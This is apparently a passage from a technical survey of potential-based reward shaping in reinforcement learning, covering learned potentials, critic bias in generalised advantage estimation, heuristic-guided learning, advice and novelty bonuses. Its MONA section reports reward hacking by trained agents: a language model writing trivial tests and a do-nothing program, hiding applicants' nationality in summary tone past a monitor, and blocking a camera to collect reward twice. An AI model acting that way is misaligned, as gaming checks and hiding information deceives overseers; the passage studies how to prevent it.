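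The corridor shows how accurate the estimate must be. Suppose Ṽ equals V*, but the agent knows only that it is correct to within a factor of 1.2. Going left from state 2 is then worth at most 0.9 × 1.2 × 0.81, or about 0.87, which is below the 0.9 for going right. With a factor of 1.3, the limit rises to about 0.95, so the agent cannot rule out going left without exploring it.

Gupta and colleagues show that approximate knowledge of V* can reduce exploration by an amount that depends on β. Their result does not measure the benefit of potential-based shaping, because their agent never receives the value estimate as a potential-based reward. They also remark that practitioners rarely use potential-based shaping and mostly prefer hand-designed rewards that may be biased.

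### The agent's own estimate as a potential

Most learning agents already have an estimate of V*, namely the one they are learning. Adamczyk and colleagues use it as the potential, multiplied by a scale η:

Φ(s) = η maxₐ Q(s, a)

The potential changes with every update, so the original theorem does not apply. For agents that keep a table and use exact averages over next states, they prove that learning still converges if

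−1 < η < (1 − γ)/(1 + γ)

The proof considers two different tables of estimates and applies the same update to both. The update multiplies the largest difference between them by at most |η| + γ(1 + η), which is below 1 for η in this range. All starting tables therefore end up at the same place, where

V(s) = V*(s)/(1 + η) and Φ(s) = ηV*(s)/(1 + η)

The final potential is an ordinary fixed function of the state, so the best actions are the same as in the original task.

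With γ = 0.99, the upper end of the range is only about 0.005, so the final potential is about half a percent of V*, too small to give much guidance. The rest of the range is negative. Negative scales push the agent away from states it values, and they did worse in the experiments with neural networks. In a small grid with γ = 0.8, the proof allows scales up to 0.11, but learning was fastest at about three times that limit, taking roughly 20 percent fewer updates than without shaping.

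The main experiment trained DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, on 40 Atari video games. It compared shaping scales (η) of 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 with no shaping, running each setting five times per game. The best overall setting was η ≈ 2, about 400 times the proven limit at γ = 0.99. The median score rose from 45 to 60 percent of human performance. With the best non-zero scale for each game, scores improved by more than 10 percent in 21 games and by more than 100 percent in five, while shaping reduced the score in six.

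The results for individual games are probably too favourable, because Adamczyk and colleagues chose each game's scale by its average score in the same runs they then compared with the unshaped agent. The highest of six noisy averages will often beat a single one even if shaping has no effect. The six games where shaping lost are more informative, because even the best of the six scales scored below the unshaped agent.

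A larger learning rate may also explain part of the gain. When an agent learns state values by temporal differences and uses ηV as the potential, its TD error is

r + γηV(s′) − ηV(s) + γV(s′) − V(s) = (1 + η)[r/(1 + η) + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Adamczyk and colleagues show that this is ordinary learning with the rewards divided by 1 + η and the learning rate multiplied by 1 + η. With η = 2, an agent that normally corrects a tenth of each error would correct three tenths. An agent that normally corrects the whole error would overshoot, but small updates can be multiplied without overshooting, which may be why scales far above the proven limit can work when each update is small. The match is not exact for the action values that DQN learns, because an extra term involving the advantages appears. Still, every scale in the Atari experiment used the same nominal learning rate, so the comparison does not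 separate the effect of the potential from the effect of faster updates.

Unlike a distance to the goal, the agent's own value estimate adds no outside information. It cannot guide the agent towards a goal it has never reached, and can only change how the agent uses what it has already learned.

### Potentials from vision-language models

A vision-language model can supply outside information without a hand-written formula. In 2026, Müller and Kudenko trained a potential on such a model's comparisons of images, and they needed to provide only a short description of the goal. Their tasks included making a simulated robot arm press a button, open a window and turn a knob on a stove. They used small vision-language models, with 8 and 16 billion parameters, because training requires many queries.

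The labels were often wrong. When the study checked 10,000 judgements per task against the true positions, accuracy was 75 percent for opening a microwave, 59 percent for pressing the button, and 48 percent for opening a drawer. Always choosing the first image would have scored 49.5 percent. On the table-top tasks, which included the button and the drawer, the model chose the second image in at least 80 percent of its answers.

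Even so, the potential sped up learning over the sparse task reward wherever the labels were better than chance, and it helped slightly on the two tasks where they were not. The study tested the effect of the reward's form by comparing the potential with RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that also learns a score from a model's preferences but gives the agent the score itself as reward. To make the comparison fair, the study added the sparse task reward to RL-VLM-F. This version did about as well as the potential in opening the window and the microwave, but it interfered with learning a good policy for the button, the stove and a light switch. Unlike the CoinRun experiments of Edwards and Isbell, this comparison included an agent that received value estimates as reward at every step, so errors in the score could change which behaviour earned the most reward.

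Müller and Kudenko then replaced the model with an artificial labeller whose accuracy they could set, and trained 20 agents per setting to open a door. Higher accuracy generally led to faster learning, and labels improved on chance-level ones from about 60 percent accuracy. Agents given mostly wrong labels were slower than unshaped agents at first. Even when every label was wrong, the agents still learned to optimise the task reward and eventually outperformed the unshaped agents. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the misleading rewards may have made the agents explore more. If so, part of the benefit in the other conditions may also come from extra exploration rather than from knowledge about the goal.

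### Two distances in a grid with lava

Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared an accurate potential with a less accurate one while keeping everything else the same. They trained 160 agents, ten for each combination of task, view and reward, and preregistered their main comparisons. The tasks were LavaCrossing and SimpleCrossing, in which a wall replaces the lava and blocks the agent without killing it. The grid is 9 × 9, and its layout changes every episode. Each agent trained for three million steps with PPO, a widely used method that trains a policy together with an estimate of its values.

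One potential is the straight-line one described earlier, and the other uses the length of the shortest path around obstacles, with the same scaling. The shortest path is a better guide to V* because an agent facing the lava may have to move sideways or even away from the goal to reach the opening, and the straight-line potential penalizes such a move.

The table gives the success rate averaged over all of training and, in brackets, the number of runs out of ten that never learned the task.

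| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line distance | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaCrossing, 7 × 7 | 0.56 (1) | 0.45 (3) | 0.84 (0) |
| LavaCrossing, 5 × 5 | 0.44 (2) | 0.45 (1) | 0.79 (0) |
| SimpleCrossing, 7 × 7 | 0.89 (0) | 0.90 (0) | 0.88 (0) |
| SimpleCrossing, 5 × 5 | 0.94 (0) | 0.82 (0) | 0.65 (3) |

On LavaCrossing, agents learned clearly faster with the shortest-path potential than with the straight-line one, with both the smaller and the larger view. They also learned faster than with no shaping, though with the larger view this difference only just reached statistical significance. The straight-line potential made no clear difference compared with no shaping. Unshaped agents mostly failed because they could not find the opening. After the early part of training they seldom died, and 88 percent of the episodes that ran out of time ended with the agent still on the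 near side of the lava. A potential that points through the opening solves this problem. On SimpleCrossing, agents learned well without shaping, so it had little to add, and with the smaller view the straight-line potential reliably slowed them down.

Both potentials increased deaths early on, because the zero potential of terminal states rewards the step into the lava. Over the first 500,000 steps with the larger view, 22.5 percent of episodes ended in lava without shaping, 28.9 percent with the shortest-path potential and 53.3 percent with the straight-line one. With the smaller view, the figures were 18.7, 43.0 and 58.2 percent. Lowering the potential of squares beside the lava made no detectable difference to learning. This change cannot penalise the fatal step, and it lowers the potential of the opening, which has lava on either side.

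Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tested a bonus that rewarded every gain in the straight-line potential without subtracting losses. None of the 20 agents with this bonus learned the task, and nearly all their final episodes contained loops. A round trip between two neighbouring squares takes six actions, including the turns, and gives a bonus of up to about 0.12. Repeated forever, this adds up to about 2 after discounting, while reaching the goal gives at most 1. Most agents could learn with the straight-line potential itself, which differs only in that it subtracts losses.

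Three of the ten agents with the shortest-path potential never learned SimpleCrossing with the smaller view, although every unshaped agent did. They moved in loops until time ran out. A likely explanation was the small positive reward that a negative potential gives for standing still. Without discounting, these agents collected between 2.51 and 2.77 in an episode that timed out, but at most 2.14 in one that reached the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar therefore added 1 to all the non-terminal potentials, which turns the reward for standing still into a small penalty. Two of ten new runs still never learned, so this reward alone cannot be the cause.

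They suggest two other causes but tested neither. An agent with a narrow view may be unable to estimate V − Φ, since Φ depends on the agent's position in the whole grid. The software also rescaled rewards during training, which may have changed the balance between the shaping reward and the task reward. The study used only one configuration of PPO and two small tasks, and ten runs per condition are too few to estimate precisely how often such failures happen.

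An accurate potential saves the most time when the agent would otherwise struggle to find the goal, as on LavaCrossing. But three runs on SimpleCrossing failed with the shortest-path potential, even though it was the more accurate of the two there as well. Reaching the goal was still the best policy in the shaped task, but those runs did not learn it in three million steps of training.

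## When errors in the critic change what is learned

PPO, the algorithm in the lava experiments, is an actor-critic method, in which the actor is the policy and the critic estimates values. Such methods train on shaped reward even if nobody has added a shaping term. Their basic learning signal is the TD error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is the task reward plus a shaping term with the potential Φ = V.

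A wrong potential cannot change the optimal policies because each state's potential cancels in the full return. Most actor-critic methods add up the shaped rewards over a shorter horizon, so the critic's errors do not cancel and can change what is learned.

### Generalised advantage estimation

After an action a in state s, a policy gradient method changes the policy's parameters in the direction

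Â(s, a) ∇log π(a|s)

Here ∇log π(a|s) is the direction that makes the action a more likely, and Â is an estimate of the advantage. Training makes an action more likely if its estimated advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

The simplest estimate is a single TD error. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, start by adding up k of them. The sum telescopes:

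δ₀ + γδ₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹δₖ₋₁ = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₖ) − V(s₀)

A larger k puts more weight on rewards that the agent actually received and less on the critic's estimate of what follows. Generalised advantage estimation avoids choosing one k by averaging over all of them, with weights 1 − λ, (1 − λ)λ, (1 − λ)λ² and so on, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. The TD error δₗ appears in every sum with k greater than l, and the weights of those sums add up to λˡ. The average is therefore

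Â = δ₀ + γλδ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

Schulman and colleagues point out that this is the shaped return discounted more steeply, by γλ instead of γ, because each δ is a shaped reward with Φ = V.

At λ = 1, the two discount factors are equal and the sum telescopes to r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … − V(s₀). The only value estimate left is V(s₀), which is a baseline because it doesn't depend on the action the agent takes. A baseline doesn't change the average update, so the update is correct on average even if the critic is completely wrong. This is because the average of ∇log π(a|s) over the policy's actions is the gradient of their total probability, which is zero since the total is always 1.

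Below λ = 1, the other estimates remain. Collecting the terms that contain V gives

Â = Σₗ (γλ)ˡ [rₗ + (1 − λ)γV(sₗ₊₁)] − V(s₀)

so each state the agent enters adds (1 − λ)γ times its estimated value. This is a value paid as a level, the form that kept the corridor agent from finishing, but here the steeper discount removes as much future reward as the level puts back, provided that V is the policy's true value function. If V is wrong, the level puts back the wrong amount.

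Training with λ below 1 is popular because it reduces noise. Suppose the critic is exact and each TD error has uncorrelated noise with variance 1. With γ = 0.99, the variance of Â is about 50 at λ = 1 and about 9 at λ = 0.95. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.95 also shortens the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γλ), from 100 steps to about 17. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, which are typical for PPO.

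Schulman and colleagues warn that bias is worse than noise because it can lead training to a poor policy even with unlimited data. They still found that the best λ was much lower than the best γ, probably because a low λ does little harm if the critic is reasonably accurate. Using generalised advantage estimation, they trained simulated two-legged and four-legged robots to run, and a simulated two-legged robot to stand up after falling.

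### The side room

Suppose the corridor has a side room off state 2 whose only exit leads back to state 2. The room's true value is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, but the critic's estimate is 2. The critic's other estimates are all correct.

When an agent enters the room from state 2, the TD error is 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 0.9 = 0.9. When it leaves, the TD error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 2 = −1.19. If it then walks to the goal, the remaining TD errors are zero, so the estimated advantage of entering the room is

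Â = 0.9 + 0.9λ × (−1.19) = 0.9 − 1.071λ

The true advantage is 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171, because the detour wastes two steps. The estimate equals this at λ = 1, but it is positive when λ is below about 0.84, so training then makes the agent more likely to enter an empty room.

The critic's error is subtracted when the agent leaves the room, but the steeper discount makes the subtraction too small to cancel the error. For any error e in the room's estimated value, the advantage of entering is −0.171 + 0.9(1 − λ)e, which is positive if e is greater than 0.19/(1 − λ).

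| λ | Estimated advantage with an error of 1.19 | Error above which the room looks attractive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | −0.12 | 3.8 |
| 1 | −0.171 | none |

A modest error in the critic is enough to change what is learned at λ = 0, but at the common setting of λ = 0.95, the critic would have to overestimate the room's value by almost four times the reward for reaching the goal.

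A designer's potential can cause the same problem. Suppose the critic has learned the correct values of the original task, and the designer then adds a potential of 1.19 in the room and zero elsewhere. The TD error is 0.9 × 1.19 + 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = 0.9 on entering the room and −1.19 on leaving it, as before. The update depends only on the sum of the potential and the critic's estimate. Once the critic has learned the values of the shaped task, V − Φ, that sum is V again and the potential has no effect on the update. Khabibullaev and Dandekar derive this last result and note that it requires a potential of zero in terminal states, correct treatment of time limits and no rescaling of rewards. Until the critic has learned the shaped task's values, a potential that leaves the optimal policies unchanged can still push the policy in the wrong direction.

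### How the critic's errors disappear, or persist

The critic's overestimate of the room normally corrects itself, because it leads the agent to visit the room, and each time the agent leaves, the negative TD error lowers the estimate. If the critic corrects a tenth of the error each time and V(2) stays at 0.9, the room stops looking attractive after 18 visits at λ = 0, after 11 at λ = 0.5 and after 3 at λ = 0.8.

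An underestimate can last longer. If V(3) is 0.5 instead of 1, the one-step advantage of going right from state 2 is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.45, while the advantage of going left is −0.171. Training at λ = 0 then moves the agent away from state 3, the only place where it could learn that the estimate is too low.

More data does not help if the critic cannot represent the correct values. Suppose the room and state 3 look identical to the critic, so it gives them the same value estimate. If the agent visits state 3 much more often than the room, that estimate will be close to 1. At λ = 0, entering the room then looks as good as going right, because both actions seem to lead to the same place. A critic that learns from a fixed set of recordings has a similar problem if none of them show anyone entering the room.

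Finally, the critic may be frozen, with its estimates fixed while the policy trains. With the estimate of 2 for the room and λ below 0.84, each round trip between state 2 and the room increases the agent's shaped return over the shorter horizon. The policy that maximises this return keeps making this trip and never reaches the goal.

Updating the critic faster does not always help, because it also makes the policy's learning signal change faster. Bahrpeyma describes the relationship between the speed of these changes and the stability of learning as unresolved.

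When the agent optimises the full return, a value estimate only guides learning, so a poor estimate can slow learning but cannot change the best policy. If the agent instead optimises over a shorter horizon, the estimate replaces the rewards beyond that horizon and becomes part of the objective. The parameter λ controls how much of the objective comes from experience and how much from the estimate.

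### Shortening the horizon on purpose

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, use this substitution to speed up learning. Their method starts with a heuristic h, a guess at V* that comes from a designer or from earlier data, and trains the agent on the reward

r + (1 − λ)γh(s′)

with the discount factor λγ. These are the reward and the discount factor in the formula for Â above, with h in place of V. At λ = 1, the agent faces the original task. At λ = 0, it picks the action with the best sum of immediate reward and discounted heuristic value. The method raises λ towards 1 during training, so the agent relies on the heuristic early and on its own experience later.

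Cheng and colleagues divide the gap between a policy and the optimal policy into two parts. The regret measures how far the policy is from the best one for the modified task, and tends to be easier to reduce when the horizon is short. The bias arises because the modified task is not the original one. It is zero for every λ if h = V*, and adding a constant to h makes no difference to either part. If h is within ε of V* in every state, the bias is at most

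ε(1 − λγ)²/(1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.9, the worst-case bound multiplies ε by 100 at λ = 0, by about 30 at λ = 0.5 and by about 3.6 at λ = 0.9, so a short horizon can greatly magnify an error.

Overestimates and underestimates do different kinds of damage. Underestimates matter along the path that an optimal policy would take, while overestimates matter wherever they might attract the agent. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend pessimistic heuristics, and call a heuristic improvable if, in every state,

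maxₐ E[r + γh(s′)] ≥ h(s)

In other words, some action must be worth at least the value that the heuristic assigns to the state. The side room fails this test because its heuristic value is 2 and its only exit is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A heuristic value of zero would pass and would also keep the agent out of the room.

The true value function of any policy, even a bad one, is improvable. Cheng and colleagues demonstrate this in a chain of ten states, with a small reward near the start on the left and a better route to the right that begins with a penalty. With no heuristic and λ = 0.5, the agent acts short-sightedly and misses the better route. Using the values of a random policy as the heuristic corrects this, because they rise in the same direction as V*. Using the values of the short-sighted policy does not correct it at λ = 0.5, even though that policy earns more from the start than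 the random one.

Their main experiments used simulated robots and SAC, a standard actor-critic algorithm. In one task, a robot arm had to reach a target with a sparse reward, and the heuristic was based on the arm's distance to the target. In four others, a neural network learned the heuristic from the returns of earlier policies. Across 30 runs per method, the short-horizon method generally learned faster than SAC alone. However, the gain was small for a running robot called HalfCheetah, and a swimming robot may have settled on a worse policy.

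Using the same heuristics as potentials, with the full horizon, made SAC learn more slowly than it did without shaping. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the potential changed the scale of the values, to which SAC is sensitive, and that the agent still had to work out the long-term consequences itself. For a hopping robot, a nearly constant λ of 0.95 worked best, and performance dropped when they raised it above 0.98. This suggests that the shorter horizon caused at least part of the gain. However, they tuned the schedule for λ separately for each task, which gave their method more adjustable settings than plain SAC.

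### MONA

A designer may also shorten the horizon for safety, if the task reward itself has flaws that the agent could exploit. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, takes the horizon down to a single step. In the method that Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) describe in *MONA*, the agent chooses the action that maximises

r(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_A, the approval, is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person or a model. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only because the overseer approves of each step, not because training rewards a step for what it later brings about.

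Farquhar and colleagues note that MONA is formally similar to heuristic-guided learning with λ = 0, but they use it for a different purpose. They want to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent needs at least two steps together to get a high reward for undesired behaviour. For example, an agent might disable a sensor and then exploit the blind spot. Ordinary training lets the later reward reinforce the earlier step, whereas under MONA the earlier step has to look useful to the overseer in its own right. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to prove that the agent has no incentive to control any state or reward after the current step. It may still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about that step.

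Experiments in three environments compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It was rewarded first for writing correct and valid tests, whether or not they covered the problem well, and then for passing them. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent responded to a problem that asked for a sorted list by writing the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent's program called the sorting function. Both agents had the same step-level rewards in training, but the MONA agent earned less measured reward overall and did better on separate, high-quality tests.

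In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the summary. In the artificial data, the applicant's cash flow predicted the rewarded decision in 70 percent of cases and nationality predicted it in all of them. With a reward of 1 for each correct decision and −1 for each wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary agent exceeded this by hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries, which were more doubtful for English applicants than for otherwise identical Welsh ones. MONA scored close to 0.4, and switching the nationality label did not affect its decisions.

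A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries, and the agent hid nationality. The penalty may not have been the cause, because the agent also hid it in a run where Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign and rewarded such mentions. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both boxes in and collect the reward twice. The approval here was a value function, calculated for a policy that does the task as intended. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the released results for agents trained with PPO, ordinary training ended with 91.5 percent reward hacking and 7.7 percent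 intended behaviour, while MONA ended with no hacking and 99.9 percent intended behaviour. When Farquhar and colleagues started MONA from a policy that always hacked, it unlearned the hack. MONA therefore changes what training reinforces, beyond keeping the agent from discovering the hack.

They then varied the horizon in this grid. With accurate approval, short horizons produced the intended behaviour and longer ones produced hacking. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, some horizon still gave good performance without hacking. A longer horizon can also lower the return. In a small decision problem they constructed, looking one step ahead earns 91 and looking two steps ahead earns −91. They also cannot guarantee that a short horizon prevents long hacks, because the agent may take the first step of one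 for some other reason.

### What the overseer has to know

As with the potential Φ = V*, looking one step ahead is enough to act optimally if the approval reflects the true optimal values. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if the approval instead uses the values of some expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. The improvement can be large. In the original corridor, a one-step agent whose approval comes from the values of the randomly moving agent walks straight to the goal.

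But an overseer who wrongly values the side room at 2 would send the agent there every time, because entering the room earns an approval of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, compared with 0.9 for going right. MONA cannot prevent this single-step reward hacking. In the programming task, for instance, an agent could hard-code the expected answers in its second step. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are easier to detect, and advise making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

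Training the overseer's approval on actual outcomes, as a critic is trained, could correct the overseer's mistakes, but with a flawed task reward it would also raise approval for hacks. In Camera Dropbox, if approval accurately forecast the flawed reward, blocking the camera would immediately receive high approval, and a one-step agent would do it. MONA therefore needs forecasts that are good enough to guide the agent through the intended task but exclude the extra reward from hacks.

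Farquhar and colleagues found that reward hacking reappeared in a test with the loan applications. Instead of asking a model to rate each summary, they gave the summary to a frozen decision-maker and used the reward for the resulting decision as approval. The agent learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, because that changed the frozen model's decisions. They expect approval to become less safe the more it depends on outcomes. At the safe end of this range, the overseer predicts whether an action would help if the overseer had to finish the task. At the other end, approval is the return the agent achieves, which makes MONA ordinary reinforcement learning.

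This kind of safety reduces performance when the agent could have found a good plan that the overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues considered MONA unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and developed it for future ones whose strategies people may be unable to check.

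In practice, an overseer's forecasts would often come from a learned model, and Heath tested this in Camera Dropbox. Two simple classifiers estimated the probabilities that an action belonged to intended behaviour and to hacking, and the approval was the first probability minus the second. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack, so the classifiers may have been too weak to teach it anything. Most settings had only one run, of at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Longer training could produce more intended behaviour, but it could also bring the hacking back.

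## Turning advice and novelty bonuses into safe shaping

MONA's approval applies to actions, and much other useful guidance also depends on more than the state. A person watching an agent may know that it should go right at a particular point without being able to assign every state a number. A novelty bonus depends on everything the agent has already seen. If a designer adds such signals directly to the reward, the agent may loop to collect them, so several researchers have looked for ways to use them without changing the optimal policies.

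### Potentials for actions

Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, let the potential depend on the action as well as the state. Their look-ahead advice is

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the action the agent takes next. The sum still telescopes, but it now leaves −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the agent's first action. The same holds from any later state, so

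Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a)

Unlike a potential over states, a potential over state-action pairs lowers the learned values of some actions more than others, and it lowers the recommended action's value most. The agent therefore has to add the potential back when it chooses, picking the action with the highest Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a).

Suppose an adviser in the corridor sets Φ to 1 for going right in state 2 and to 0 for everything else. Going right from state 2 then earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, which lowers that action's optimal value from 0.9 to −0.1. Going left keeps its value of 0.729, so an agent that compares these values turns back, against the advice. If the agent adds the potential back before comparing, going right is again worth 0.9, and the agent chooses it. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) also point out in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based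 Advice* that an expert who gives one good action a potential of 1 discourages that action.

With the correction, the advice acts as initial estimates, much as a potential over states does in Q-learning. It guides the agent's first choices, and experience gradually overrides it.

Look-back advice uses the previous state and action, s₋ and a₋, instead of the next ones:

F = Φ(s, a) − Φ(s₋, a₋)/γ

From any step onwards, these rewards add up to −Φ(s₋, a₋)/γ. The agent can no longer change that amount, so its choice of action needs no correction. However, the reward depends on how the agent reached the state, which an ordinary table of action values doesn't record. Harutyunyan and colleagues note that the 2003 theory covers only the look-ahead form.

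### Can any bonus become a potential?

To set a good action potential by hand, the adviser has to know which states and actions follow which. Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted the expert to write down a bonus directly and leave the potential to the program. Call the expert's bonus R†. The agent learns a second value function, Φ, from the reward −R†, alongside its usual estimates, and receives the shaping term

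F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′, a′) − Φₜ(s, a)

Once Φ matches the true values for the current policy, it satisfies the Bellman equation Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′, a′)], so the average of F equals R†(s, a). They also calculated that shaping changes each action's value only by its initial potential, Φ₀(s, a), so the agent would need no correction if Φ started at zero.

These two results conflict. If F equals the expert's bonus on average, the agent faces the same incentives as one that receives the bonus directly, and the necessity half of the 1999 theorem rules out a general guarantee that an arbitrary bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

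Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the error. The calculation with Φ₀ is correct only for the first state and action the agent meets. At a later step t, the sum telescopes to the negative of the current potential, −Φₜ(s, a), which is not zero and differs between actions. Since Φ estimates the value of −R†, subtracting it adds the value of the expert's bonus. Once Φ had settled, a bonus of 0.3 for every step to the right in the corridor would again make shuttling better than finishing.

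The 2015 experiments had not revealed this problem. On a 20 × 20 grid with a bonus for moving right or down, agents that received the plain bonus learned to move in a cycle instead of going to the goal, while agents with the learned potential Φ reached the goal sooner than agents without shaping. But the advice was good, and 100 episodes may have been too few for Φ to settle. Behboudian and colleagues tested bad advice in a grid of four squares, where the expert rewarded moves away from the goal. Agents using the 2015 method did not settle on the shortest route, even with more exploration.

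Adding Φₜ back to the action values restored the optimal policy, but even with good advice, the corrected agents learned more slowly than agents without advice. Positive advice drives Φ further below zero as training goes on, so the agent adds back a more negative number than the one that shaped its earlier rewards, which biases it against the action the expert recommended.

Behboudian and colleagues therefore proposed keeping the advice out of the reward. In policy-invariant explicit shaping, Q learns from the task reward alone, and the agent picks the action with the highest

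Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

where −Φ is again the estimated value of the expert's bonus. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. From then on the agent acts on the task values alone, so it can still find the optimal policy if enough training remains. It did so in the four-square grid despite the bad advice, and good advice sped up learning in the larger grid and in balancing a pole.

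C is hard to choose. In the four-square grid, the best value tested was 5 for bad advice and 50 for good advice, but a designer who knew whether the advice was good would have little need for the safeguard. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the same criticism, that a fixed schedule can waste training on bad advice and give good advice too little time.

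### Paying a novelty bonus and taking it back

Intrinsic motivation means rewarding an agent for things such as novelty and surprise. One widely used version, random network distillation, trains a neural network to predict the output of another network with fixed random weights. The agent gets a bonus when the prediction is poor, which usually means the observation is unfamiliar. Bonuses for unpredictability can trap an agent in front of a screen that shows random images, a failure known as the noisy TV problem.

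Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, let the agent collect its bonuses as usual and then take them all back on the last step. If the steps of an episode are numbered from 0 to N − 1 and their bonuses are F₀, F₁ and so on, the last shaping reward is

−(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_{N−2}/γ)

The powers of γ make up for the discounting between each bonus and its repayment.

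The table shows the shaping rewards for the three-step walk from state 1 of the corridor to G, with a bonus of 1 for entering each new state before G. It covers three cases, in which the bonuses are never taken back, are taken back at the end, or are each taken back one step later.

| Move | Plain bonus | Repaid at the end | Repaid one step later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 3 | 1 | 1 | −0.11 |
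| 3 to G | 0 | −2.35 | −1.11 |
| Discounted total | 1.9 | 0 | 0 |

Taking back the bonuses at the end requires a deduction of 1/0.81 + 1/0.9, or about 2.35. Discounted by two steps, the deduction is 1.9, which equals the discounted total of the bonuses the agent received. After the first step, the remaining shaping rewards add up to −1/0.9, or about −1.11, whatever the agent does next. A detour through more new states would add bonuses and increase the deduction to match.

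The proof assumes that the bonus at each step doesn't depend on later actions. This is true of most novelty bonuses but not of most "empowerment" rewards, which measure how much influence the agent's future actions have.

Most shaping aims to shorten the delay before the agent receives useful information. Here the deduction is deliberately late, because an agent that soon learned that its bonuses cancel out would stop following them. However, the delay may at first teach the agent that places near the end of an episode are bad, even if it has yet to explore them. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tested a normalised version that subtracts the average bonus from each bonus, so that the final deduction averages zero. The deduction can also be very large. With γ = 0.99, a bonus received 1,000 steps before the end leads to a deduction about 23,000 times its size.

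Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, generalised the scheme to other repayment times. In generalised reward matching, the shaping reward at step t is

F′ₜ = Fₜ − Σᵢ γⁱ⁻ᵗ Fᵢ mₜ,ᵢ

where mₜ,ᵢ is the share of the bonus from step i that the program takes back at step t. The shares for each bonus must add up to 1 by the end of the episode, and no repayment may come before its bonus. Forbes and colleagues proved that every potential-based term that satisfies their condition for preserving the optimal policies can be written this way. Repayment after one step amounts to a changing potential, equal to the novelty of the state just entered divided by γ.

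Dopamine neurons fire much as a TD error would predict, but they also respond to novel stimuli that have no obvious connection with reward. Kakade and Dayan suggested in 2002 that these responses carry bonuses for exploration, including shaping bonuses. Some of these neurons show a brief burst followed by a dip, as they would if a bonus were given on arrival and taken back afterwards.

### Repayment in DoorKey

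Forbes and colleagues tried several delays in DoorKey, a grid with a key and a locked door, using a bonus of α/n for the nth visit to a square in an episode. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, the agent loses at most 0.005 by wasting a step but earns 0.0125 for a second visit to a square. An agent that receives the plain bonus therefore does better by revisiting squares on its way to the goal. The table shows the results at this setting.

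| Reward | Training steps to converge | Average episode length |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | never | 634.8 |
| Plain bonus | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Repaid at the end | never | 634.7 |
| Repaid at the end, normalised | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| Repaid after 10 steps | 1.18 million | 37.6 |
| Repaid after 10 steps, normalised | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| Repaid after 1 step | 5.86 million | 35.7 |
| Repaid after 1 step, normalised | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

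Repayment after 10 steps gave fast learning and short routes with or without normalisation. Repayment after one step gave the shortest routes but slower learning. Forbes and colleagues attribute this to the small negative reward for staying in a novel region, which is the −0.11 in the corridor example. With a smaller bonus and γ = 0.99, the plain bonus did little harm, and normalised repayment at the end increased learning time from 1.46 to 1.67 million steps. The figures appear to come from one training run per method, with 16 parallel copies of the grid, so they give little indication of how much results vary between runs.

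### Montezuma's Revenge

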